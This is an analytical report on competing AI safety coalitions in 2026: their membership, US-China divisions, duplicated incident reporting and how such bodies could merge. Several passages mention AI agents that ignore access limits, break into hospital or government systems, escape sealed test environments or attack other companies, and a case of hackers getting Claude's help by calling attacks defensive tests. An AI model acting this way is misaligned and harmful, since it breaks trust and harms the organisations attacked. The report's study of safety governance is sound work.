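None of the three companies is known to have answered Cohere directly. Chris Lehane of OpenAI came closest when he said that the companies did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. His statement partly answers Gomez's complaint that the labs wanted to bend competition rules, though it was Anthropic that had asked for the waiver, and it leaves open his question about who gets to write the standards.

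Other critics said the labs were trying to set the terms of their own oversight. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models. These replies are evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but a company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer those that suit its business.

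The law that Amodei called for in November would take the final decision away from the labs, which is close to what Gomez wants. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, still called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb its fixed costs while makers of many small, customised models can't. AI safety advocates reply that people can download small models and remove their safeguards, so exempting every small developer would leave that danger in place.

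### Companies that use AI form their own groups

On 19 November 2026, seven large businesses launched America's AI Deployer Council to give companies that use AI more influence over policy. They were FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines, according to *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026). In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation".

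John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave an example of what they were missing. He said AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses still have to deal with the risk. A hospital could keep using an agent for weeks after its developer learned that the agent sometimes ignores limits on its access.

The council also worries about what happens if a developer switches off a model after an incident. Suppose United used a model to reassign crews during storms. Withdrawing the model might protect the public from a dangerous flaw, but doing it without notice during a storm could strand thousands of passengers. United would want a warning and time to move to another system, but a developer trying to stop an agent that was attacking other companies might not be able to wait.

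The council fits the first step well, because its members lack both information and a vote. The trigger is less clear, although the federal government had until then consulted mostly AI and technology companies, most visibly for the White House accord in September. The council wants to influence policy and has no known plans to exchange safety findings, so it competes more with the developers for officials' attention than with the FMF for members.

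In July, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began recruiting companies for an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, another group that would share information. The alliance, which JPMorgan had helped to found, approached more than 40 companies in banking, energy, water, transport and other industries, and one person involved said it aimed to be fully working by the end of the year, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. The US government's Gold Eagle initiative, launched the same month, brings developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies together to share vulnerabilities that AI models have found.

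A bank could therefore hear about a software flaw from Gold Eagle, Dimon's group and its industry's information-sharing centre, and still not learn from the developer why the bank's AI agent had misbehaved. Another forum for users doesn't solve that problem unless developers agree to contribute to it. As drafted, SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed incident exchange, might help more, because the alliance would analyse the reports it received and notify affected parties.

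### Refusal, choice or disagreement over open weights?

Membership in these alliances doesn't divide neatly between closed and open developers. In November the software company ServiceNow announced another alliance, which helps businesses monitor and control the AI they use. The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe* lists 11 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division.

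| Company | FMF | Open Secure AI Alliance | Planning SAFA | White House accord | ServiceNow's alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
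| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Microsoft and Amazon are the clearest exceptions to the two-camp account, since both belong to the FMF and to Nvidia's alliance. Their large cloud businesses have customers who use open and closed models, so they have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with both groups. Cohere doesn't fit neatly either. Two months after accusing the American labs of wanting a cartel, it joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the Paris call, BetaKit reported. The signatories promised some independent testing and early warnings. Cohere seems willing to accept common rules when governments help to write them.

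Disagreement over open weights might explain Anthropic's absence from the alliance, but it can't easily explain the absence of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Those three signed the open letter in support of open-weight models, yet none of them is on Nvidia's list. Anthropic was the one major exception among the large AI companies in not signing, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but his company did not sign it.

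Signing a letter commits a company to little, and a company can support open models in general but still be unwilling to give its own security tools to competitors. OpenAI had a further reason to stay away, since the alliance's founding statement uses an attack by OpenAI's agents as its main example. TechRadar thought OpenAI's absence made sense for that reason but was puzzled by Google's and Anthropic's.

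The three companies may also have been refused, because the Linux Foundation now vets applicants. But they were already absent in July, before the Foundation took charge, so refusal could explain that absence only if Nvidia itself kept them out. OpenAI was still not a member in October, a month after the handover, so Nvidia's control of the alliance was probably not the only obstacle. The companies could settle much of this by saying whether they were invited and whether they applied.

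Losing access to a product can also make a company want alternatives, even when no coalition has excluded it. In June, the US government temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, according to BetaKit. That month, Gomez (2026) described the options as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom" in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*. A looser admission rule at the FMF would not have restored that access.

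Exclusion from a coalition is therefore not the proven cause of any of these bodies. It partly explains the AI Alliance, whose smaller members could not have joined the FMF, and it explains the Deployer Council better. For the Open Secure AI Alliance, the refusals by closed models and the campaign for open weights seem more important. The companies that formed SAFA already had a coalition but wanted one with more power.

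### What rival bodies cost

More bodies can mean more reports about the same incident. Suppose a developer needs 40 hours to investigate an incident and write the first report, and another 10 hours to adapt it for each additional body. Reporting to three bodies takes 60 hours. That is little work for a company with 200 safety staff, but it would occupy a safety staff of two for most of a week. Sacks raised the problem of fixed costs when criticising a proposed law, but voluntary bodies can also create it if customers expect suppliers to belong to all of them.

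The duplication is still mostly a future risk, because the FMF's exchange is voluntary, SAFE is a draft and SAFA doesn't exist. But the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. SAFA's planners hope to launch it at about the same time, and it would approve auditors. If SAFA rejects an auditor that one of these companies has just hired, the company may have to pay for much of the work again.

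Splitting reports between bodies may do more harm than duplicating them. Suppose six developers each have the same kind of near miss, and analysts need four reports to recognise the pattern. They will recognise it if one body receives all six reports, but not if two bodies receive three each. Developers that worry about paperwork will try to send each report to only one body, which makes a missed pattern more likely.

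A developer may also choose the body with the weaker standard. If SAFA's auditors required three months of tests and another body's required three weeks, a company in a hurry would be tempted by the shorter process, and its customers might see only that it had a certificate. Neither the FMF nor the Open Secure AI Alliance is known to certify models, so developers can't make this choice yet. But certificates for related products are already appearing. ServiceNow requires some of its partners' products to pass its own certification before it lists them for customers.

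The history of credit ratings raises a difficulty for Cohere. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from the two leaders. The leaders' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. More competition did not help as long as the rated companies could choose and pay their raters. An AI standards body could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, or by making developers publish every audit they start, including those they abandon.

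### What competing standards add

Competition between bodies is most useful when nobody knows which test is right. One body might check whether an agent stays inside a sealed test environment, while another checks whether human supervisors notice when it gets out. If only the first test existed, every developer would prepare for it, and the whole industry could overlook poor supervision. Customers learn more about a model that has to pass both tests.

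A rival can also push an older body to act. Nvidia's alliance gives the FMF another reason to carry out its plan to try sharing information with outsiders, though it can't have prompted the plan, which the FMF announced five months before the alliance appeared. If the FMF waits too long, the developers it wants to reach may already be sending their reports to SAFE.

Small developers gain some bargaining power as well. If SAFA set a threshold that protected its founders, a developer could follow another body's standard and ask customers to compare the two. This would work only if customers could tell whether the other standard was weaker or just different, so both bodies would have to publish their tests and the reasons for them. If SAFA's standard were the only one, a small developer would have to complain to its competitors or to a court.

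These benefits apply much more to tests and tools than to warnings. Two competing tests can each find something the other misses, but splitting incident reports between two bodies may leave each with too few to recognise a pattern. Microsoft and Amazon could help, since they belong to both the FMF and the Open Secure AI Alliance and would see a pattern that ran across the two. But they may not be able to warn anyone, because the FMF's agreement, whose terms are secret, may forbid members to pass on what they learn.

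## Coalitions divided by country

Microsoft and Amazon belong to two coalitions and can see what happens in both, but no developer is known to belong to both an American and a Chinese coalition. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are American, although its published membership criteria don't mention nationality.

### How nationality decides membership without a rule

Export controls can keep a developer out even if every member wants it in. The US Commerce Department's Entity List covers foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods, software or unpublished technology without a licence. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu AI, the Beijing developer now called Z.ai. If the FMF's members voted to admit Z.ai, each might still need a licence before telling it how a weakness worked.

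FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, had no rule against Chinese members. But it suspended Huawei in 2019, after the company was added to the same list, because American rules now restricted what other members could tell it.

Governments can also restrict access to a particular model. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners anywhere use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a Commerce Department licence, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic took both models offline to comply, though the company thought the security concern did not justify the order. While the order stood, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let Mistral's engineers test Fable 5, even if the two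 companies had agreed to the testing.

Leaders at that month's G7 summit discussed an exception for "trusted partners", which officials would vet for national security risks. Governments would then decide who could join a test, but would judge each organisation separately instead of excluding whole countries.

Security clearances have a similar effect. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, runs some tests in classified settings, and governments rarely clear foreigners for such work. Governments can usually share classified findings with each other only if they have agreed how to protect them. Canada and France announced such an agreement in June (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). A developer in a country without such an agreement receives an unclassified summary at best.

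When a government convenes a coalition, its foreign policy influences whom it invites. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 11 governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would share information and research, The Logic reported. China was not one of them. Australia and Canada have since gone further and agreed to exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Chinese developers have no institute from their own country in these exchanges.

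Members may also worry about who else will see a warning they share. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require a company to report a security vulnerability in its own network product to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a vulnerability. If it does, and Anthropic told a Chinese developer about a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models, Chinese officials might have the details before either company had a fix. A Chinese developer has a similar reason for caution, since no published FMF rule prevents a member from passing a warning to American intelligence agencies.

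### China's own commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). A research academy under China's industry ministry serves as the alliance's secretariat. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems.

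Most of this resembled the international commitments that developers had signed in Seoul seven months earlier. The Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The AIIA's text had no equivalent of that second promise. In July 2025 the AIIA issued a revised framework, which added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier models. The commitments are voluntary and do not create a channel for signatories to exchange findings.

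Zhipu signed both sets of commitments. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 original Seoul signatories, and two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Zhipu made the same Seoul commitments as OpenAI and Google eight months before the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List.

| Arrangement | Date | American developers | Chinese developers | Exchange of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
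| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Zhipu; later MiniMax and 01.AI | None |
| AIIA commitments | December 2024 | None | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | None |
| FMF agreement | March 2025 | All six members | None | Private, among members |
| Paris call | November 2026 | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | Public repository planned |

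Only the Seoul commitments have signatories from both countries, and a company could sign them without sharing any information with competitors. Three Chinese developers accepted the Seoul text, so this division does not show that Chinese developers reject common safety rules. They have had no public opportunity to join or decline an exchange like the FMF's.

China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it in July 2025. The government said the organization should promote joint innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and bring countries' governance rules and technical standards closer together. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn.

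The proposal left interested countries to work out the membership rules. Since it was addressed to governments, developers would presumably take part through their governments. Such an organisation could help two countries agree on how to describe an incident, but its stated aims did not include having companies share jailbreaks with each other. A promise of technology and training may matter more than such sharing to poorer countries, which have no frontier developers and no seat in the FMF.

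### A channel aimed at Chinese developers

Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the FMF to help each other detect Chinese developers that train on their models' outputs, which is known as distillation. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek had signed the AIIA's commitments and MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments, but neither set covers distillation.

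Suppose Anthropic notices 500 accounts that share a few payment cards and send similar programming questions around the clock. If it closes them, their owner can open new accounts with OpenAI. If Anthropic shares a description of the pattern, OpenAI can recognise the new accounts on the first day. The description would be useless if the owner could read it too, because they would change the cards and vary the questions.

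A channel for this kind of information can't sensibly admit the developers its members are watching. It might admit one of them later, after the copying had stopped, but that developer would then learn how it had been caught. The members' best way to check that it hadn't started copying again would be to use the same detection methods, which it would now know.

The other exchanges in the FMF don't have this problem. Members could keep their distillation warnings in a separate group and still tell DeepSeek about a dangerous jailbreak that works on its model, without revealing how Anthropic identifies suspicious accounts. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism offers a mildly encouraging precedent, since it eventually admitted TikTok despite earlier concerns about the company's ties to China. But TikTok was a platform that terrorists might use, and nobody had accused it of copying the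 other members' products.

Accusations also need a fair procedure. Anthropic relied on its own evidence, and an accused developer cannot dispute that evidence within the FMF because it is not a member. If all six members then treat the developer as hostile, it could lose access to several of them because one made a mistake. An independent reviewer could check the account records before the other members act.

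Commercial restrictions make cooperation even harder. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where it doesn't sell Claude. OpenAI tested Claude through the ordinary interface in 2025, but DeepSeek could not do the same without special permission. Anthropic can test DeepSeek's open-weight models at any time because anyone can download them.

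### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Seven companies took part in the meeting, according to Libnanews (2026), but ten signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the ten as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands also signed, as did four civil society groups.

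The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French president's office, begins with a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Evaluators are to pay particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The planned public repository could hold test results, benchmarking tools and protocols for attacking models to find their weaknesses.

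Developers also agreed to report their models' known risks publicly, admit qualified independent evaluators and build in ways to shut a model down. Signatories promised to improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when large-scale harm crosses a border.

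The promise to improve warnings matters most for developers outside the FMF, but it is also one of the vaguest. The signatories did not agree on whom Mistral should call, for example, or how soon, if one of its agents broke into a Japanese hospital's computers. Libnanews reported that the Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the call sets no shared limits on risk and that the French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

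Another weakness of the commitment on safety standards is that a company's obligations depend on where it operates, because developers must comply with standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The clause adds little in a country whose authorities have recognised no standards.

#### Who was missing

Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear why. The US government did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. Four American companies signed anyway. So did the Japanese company Sakana AI and the British company Synthesia, although Japan and Britain attended without signing. A Chinese developer could therefore probably sign without waiting for Beijing, since the declaration is open to new endorsements, but it might not want to without official approval.

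The Chinese government did not sign either, and ABC Color did not list it among the attending governments. It may not have been invited. In February 2025 China signed an earlier Paris declaration on open and ethical AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). So China will sign a broad statement at a French summit, at least one that calls for less detail about its developers' models.

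By September 2026, 22 world leaders had called on governments to share reports of serious AI incidents and explore creating a new institution under the United Nations. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Most of the developers whose agents might cause such incidents are in those four countries.

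A less demanding pledge attracted Google. In November, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended an event hosted by King Charles III, where the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI. They are called the Dumfries House Principles, after the Scottish house where the group first met. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, the principles include making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always keeping humans in control. The report does not mention data sharing. Developers can support such principles without showing competitors anything, so the principles are easy to endorse but give little help to an engineer trying to fix a jailbreak.

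### What could safely cross a border

The security case for national limits is strong for some findings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations by presenting the attacks as defensive testing. A collection of working jailbreaks would have saved them effort. If a Chinese member of the FMF had to pass such a collection to its government, the other members could not stop the government from using it. Governments elsewhere could also misuse the collection, but that is a reason to limit its circulation everywhere.

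The case for sharing warnings with Chinese developers is that people around the world download their open-weight models, so a jailbreak that works on one can endanger people in Texas as easily as in Shanghai. Withholding a warning from one of these developers protects nobody, because an attacker blocked by Claude can turn to that developer's unprotected model.

Much of the disagreement disappears when each finding is considered separately. A finding is fairly safe to share if it helps the recipient defend itself, reveals little about the sender's models and gives an attacker nothing new.

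| Finding | Risk of sending it abroad | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent entered your system on Monday" | Very low | Tell the victim at once |
| Name of a malicious software package an agent has released | Low | Publish it |
| A mistake in test settings that let an agent reach the internet | Low | Publish it once the tester has fixed it |
| General description of a jailbreak technique | Moderate | Share it after a short delay |
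| Full text of a jailbreak for biological weapons | High | Send it only to developers whose models it affects, after government review |
| Unreleased models' test scores, or signs used to catch distillation | High | Keep it at home |

Even an apparently harmless warning can alert an attacker. If OpenAI tells a Chinese developer that a certain group is attacking it, and the group works for the Chinese state, the group may learn that OpenAI has noticed. Warnings about a developer's own runaway agents are the best place to start, because they carry much less of this risk when there is no human attacker to alert.

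Chinese and American law both seem to leave some room for direct warnings. China's 2021 rules prohibit sending undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations, except to the product's maker. Z.ai could therefore tell OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-6 Astra, but perhaps not the whole FMF. One American export control on hacking technology exempts vulnerability disclosure, but a warning to a company on the Entity List may still need a licence. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so Chinese developers could read the Paris call's repository without permission.

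Governments could pass on warnings that companies can't. Senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Five days later, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel would help with a serious attack, but a developer with an urgent warning would have to persuade its own government to pass it on, and the other government to tell the right company. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in December, wants a global AI agreement ready for the group's November 2027 summit. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the agreement could at least settle what such a warning should contain.

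In the meantime, developers and governments could take the simpler step of each publishing a contact address that someone reads day and night. This would reveal nothing about any model, and it would work as well between the United States and China as between the United States and Australia. When OpenAI told Australia in September that an agent had got into a government health portal, it wrote to a public mailbox. Australia is a close American ally, so distrust is unlikely to explain why OpenAI used that channel.

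## When rival bodies merge or recognise each other

Two rival coalitions can exchange contact addresses without settling anything else. To merge, they have to agree on who belongs, who votes and who may read what. The merger may leave members of the larger coalition worse off.

### What a merger is worth in Example B

In Example B, six developers gain from pooling safety findings but lose from helping their competitors, and each developer outside a pool does harm d to each member. Suppose they form a pool of four and a pool of two. Each of the four gets 9 − 2d and each of the two gets 5 − 4d. If the pools merge, each of the six gets 5.

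| d | Each of the four, apart | Each of the two, apart | Total, apart | Total, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 38 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 6 | −1 | 22 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 4 | −5 | 6 | 30 |

The two want to merge whenever d is above zero. A merger makes the six better off as a group once d exceeds 1, but the four gain only once d exceeds 2. Between those values, the four would vote against merging.

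A payment can solve this. At d = 1.5, each of the four would lose 1 by merging and each of the two would gain 6. If each of the two pays an entry fee and the four share the money equally, each of the four receives half a fee. Any fee between 2 and 6 therefore leaves everyone better off. With a fee of 4, each of the four ends up with 7 and each of the two with 1. Instead of money, the smaller pool could contribute computing time or give up its own standard. At d = 0.5 no fee would work, because the four would together lose 12 and the two would together gain only 4.

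At d = 2.5 the four would accept the merger without a fee, because each would get 5 instead of 4. But they would rather admit only one of the two, because each member of the new pool of five would then get 5.5. The newcomer would gain by accepting, since its payoff would rise from −5. Its former partner would fall to −12.5, and the five would have no reason to admit it for free. It could still offer to pay to join, but it would have little bargaining power over the fee.

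So with the same developers and preferences, a vote on the whole union produces a pool of six, while separate applications produce a pool of five. The two applicants can protect themselves by agreeing beforehand that neither will join without the other.

The example also assumes that the harm is equal in both directions. In the attack on Hugging Face, a member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) harmed a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, and there is no known case of the reverse. If the two did no harm to the four, each of the four would get 9 if the groups stayed apart and 5 if they merged, however much harm the two suffered. The four would then merge only for a fee, which the two could afford only if d were above 2.

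### Why four earlier pairs united

By 1993 the two Unix alliances formed in 1988 faced a common competitor. Microsoft was about to sell Windows NT to the businesses that bought Unix computers. Customers put off by incompatible versions of Unix could buy NT instead, so each camp's separate standard reduced the other camp's sales, which amounts to a rise in d. Companies from both camps drew up a common list of programming interfaces and gave it to X/Open, an older standards body. In 1994 the Open Software Foundation (OSF) reorganised, and Sun, a leading backer of Unix International, became one of its sponsors. The OSF and X/Open combined as The Open Group in February 1996.

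Makers of connected household devices had a similar problem. The AllSeen Alliance, which grew out of Qualcomm's technology, and the Open Interconnect Consortium, led by Intel and Samsung, each had its own way for a refrigerator to communicate with a phone. A manufacturer had to choose one or pay to support both. In February 2016 the consortium renamed itself the Open Connectivity Foundation, and Qualcomm and Microsoft joined it while still belonging to AllSeen. *This Mega Tech Consortium Wants to Connect All Our Devices* (Darrow, 2016) reported that the two groups merged that October to speed up the adoption of connected devices.

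A deadline, more than rivalry, led the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments founded in 2020, to join with the AI programme of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement that ran out in December 2023. Talks on a new agreement failed, and the members extended the old one by six months. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), a working group then offered a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and forming a joint partnership with it. GPAI's executive council approved the final terms on 26 June 2024. Ministers had two days to object, and the hosting agreement expired two days after that.

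The governments also had a positive reason. Science|Business (2024) reported that they wanted to bring more developing countries into the debate on AI policy.

The quickest of the four unions involved two protocols, sets of rules that let AI agents built by different companies exchange tasks. IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025. Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) a month later, and by June Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow had joined Google in a common project. In August, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that IBM's protocol would merge into Google's. Blair, who works for IBM, and Segal, who works for Google, described the two teams as a natural fit. IBM probably also saw that customers were unlikely to support a second protocol when six other large companies had chosen Google's.

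### Who gave up what

The Open Group took the most cautious approach. X/Open continued to publish specifications and certify products, and the OSF continued to organise the development of new technology. But The Open Group (1996) announced that one management team would run both organisations, that it was looking for a new chief executive, and that a single customer council would replace the two existing ones. Every OSF sponsor and X/Open shareholder got a representative on a single advisory board, alongside the software vendors and users from the two old boards. Each company kept its representation, although its share of the votes must have shrunk.

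AllSeen gave up more, since the merged group kept the Open Connectivity Foundation's name and bylaws. But Qualcomm had a seat on the enlarged 14-company board, as did Intel and Samsung. A company has less to lose when its own organisation disappears if it already has a seat in the other one.

GPAI did nearly the opposite of AllSeen, keeping its name but giving up its own administrative structure. The joint partnership uses the OECD's secretariat, financial regulations and rules of procedure. In return, every country has equal standing whether or not it belongs to the OECD, and the partnership decides by consensus, so India can block a new member as easily as the United States can. However, only OECD members adopt the OECD's overall budget, which includes the partnership's budget.

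IBM stopped developing its protocol and got one of eight seats on A2A's technical steering committee. The project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives each seat one vote and sets the quorum at half the members. A majority of those present is normally enough, so three votes can decide a matter at a meeting of four. The seats are guaranteed only for a start-up phase. The committee is to choose a permanent way of filling them 18 months after the project began in June 2025, unless it picks another date, so IBM's guarantee could end this December.

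No smaller or weaker side is known to have paid an entry fee in cash. GPAI members outside the OECD now pay €20,000 a year instead of €54,000, because the partnership no longer needs two overlapping secretariats. The concessions over names, rules and technology resemble the payments in Example B, but nobody has shown that the larger sides would have refused without them.

#### Property and old members

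Unix was the hardest case, because AT&T owned the original code and the OSF had set out to build a version free of AT&T's licences (Salus 2015). Novell, which bought AT&T's Unix business, handed the UNIX trademark to X/Open in 1993. X/Open then let any company call its system UNIX if the system met the published specification, whatever code it used, so the two camps no longer had to agree on whose code was the real Unix.

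The two newer technology mergers relied on open-source licences for much of this. According to BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)* page, IBM had released its protocol under the Apache licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. The A2A project could therefore adopt parts of it without negotiating with every contributor. IBM closed the old repository to changes but left it readable, and gave users a migration guide and an adapter. In its announcement, the Open Connectivity Foundation (2016) promised that existing devices from both groups would work together and that engineers would combine the two code bases over time, but it did not explain what would happen to members' patents.

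All OECD and existing GPAI countries automatically became members of GPAI together, 44 in total according to the OECD (2024), because they had all already accepted the same principles on AI. This avoided the problem at d = 2.5, where existing members pick the newcomer they prefer. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, countries that apply later must accept the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that they promote responsible AI, be able to nominate experts, and then win a unanimous vote of the existing members. The partnership has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union.

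A union of two rivals can still leave out the companies that matter most. Amazon, Apple and Google were not on the merged device group's board, and in 2019 they and the Zigbee Alliance started another project, which produced the competing standard Matter. These four cases are also weak evidence of how often mergers work, because all four went ahead, and attempts that failed early would have left fewer records.

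### What AI coalitions would need

The earlier bodies mostly shared specifications, code and policy papers, which they intended to publish anyway. The FMF holds working jailbreaks that six companies supplied in confidence. A merger of AI safety coalitions would therefore have to start by settling how to handle confidential material from members, a problem the Unix vendors never had.

A company that sends the FMF a jailbreak today expects only five other companies to read it. Under the draft for SAFE, the incident-report exchange proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance, members would publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate. A merged body could not apply both rules to the same report. It could restrict some reports to the six FMF companies and open the rest to everyone, but the small developers would then have merged with the FMF without gaining access to its warnings.

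Transferring past findings to the merged body also requires the consent of whoever supplied them. If one company contributed 150 of an archive's 300 findings and refuses, half the archive cannot be transferred. With a joint dataset, one refusal could hold up the whole set if nobody can separate the contributions. A coalition could avoid most of these problems by asking senders, when they submit each finding, to allow its transfer to any successor with equally strict protections.

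Newcomers need equal standing, which a vote alone may not give them. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) spent two years setting test thresholds and then merged with a body of open-weight developers, the newcomers could vote on the next threshold but would inherit the existing ones. A right to reopen the founders' decisions during the first year would be fairer, and would also make the founders more careful about what they adopted before the merger.

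A neutral host seems to matter a great deal. In three of the four unions, the two sides already shared one. The Linux Foundation hosted both agent protocols and both device code projects, and the OECD housed GPAI's secretariat. The members had therefore worked under the same host's rules before they had to trust each other with votes. A2A moved again in August 2026, to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation argued in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that A2A's more than 150 partner organisations, including direct competitors, would stay together only if none of them controlled the protocol. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but the earlier unions support its argument.

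The Linux Foundation is the obvious candidate for AI safety too, since it runs the Open Secure AI Alliance. Closed developers might doubt its neutrality because it has campaigned for open-weight models, but they already work with it on security. In June 2026 it launched Akrites, a joint team that fixes and discloses vulnerabilities in important open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). Every FMF member except Meta takes part (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division), along with Nvidia, Cisco, IBM and Red Hat. Akrites deals with flaws in ordinary software, where a patch usually ends the danger, so the companies may still be less willing to share jailbreaks of their models.

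Lawyers would also have to clear the merger. A refusal by the only remaining coalition harms an outsider more than a refusal by one of two, so a merged body would need clearer reasons for turning applicants away. To keep the American protection against triple damages for joint research, it would have to notify the government of its new members. It might also need export licences before sharing the older findings with members in some countries.

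### Links short of a merger

In Example B, a limited link between the pools can do more good than a merger. Suppose the two pools stay separate but warn each other about dangerous incidents, and this halves the harm between them with no downside. At d = 1.5, each of the four would get 7.5 and each of the two would get 2. The total is 34, compared with 22 if they do nothing and 30 if they merge. The link gives a higher total than a merger as long as d is below 2, because it removes part of the harm without making competitors share everything else. The two would still prefer a merger, which would give them 5 each. The halving is an invented assumption, and a link that only produced meetings would reduce the harm by much less.

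Shared members are the easiest link between coalitions, because the coalitions don't have to agree on anything. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, belong to both the FMF and the Open Secure AI Alliance and could press them to adopt compatible rules. Shared membership can also make a later merger easier. The X Consortium, which maintained a widely used system for displaying windows on Unix screens, handed its work to The Open Group soon after that body formed. In an Open Group press release, the consortium's president gave the "overlapping membership of the two organizations" as one of his reasons.

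A common report format saves work and makes incidents comparable. The developer in the earlier example spends 60 hours reporting one incident to three bodies. A shared form that cut each adaptation to one hour would reduce the total to 42. Analysts could also count similar cases across bodies without seeing every detail, if the form used the same categories for what the agent did, what access it had and whether it caused harm. Each coalition could keep its own rule on who reads the full report.

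Two bodies could share a host and keep everything else separate. The same foundation now hosts A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, but each has kept its own technical steering committee, as Forkast reported. This makes it easier to coordinate security fixes without forcing either project to accept the other's technical choices.

#### Recognising each other's tests

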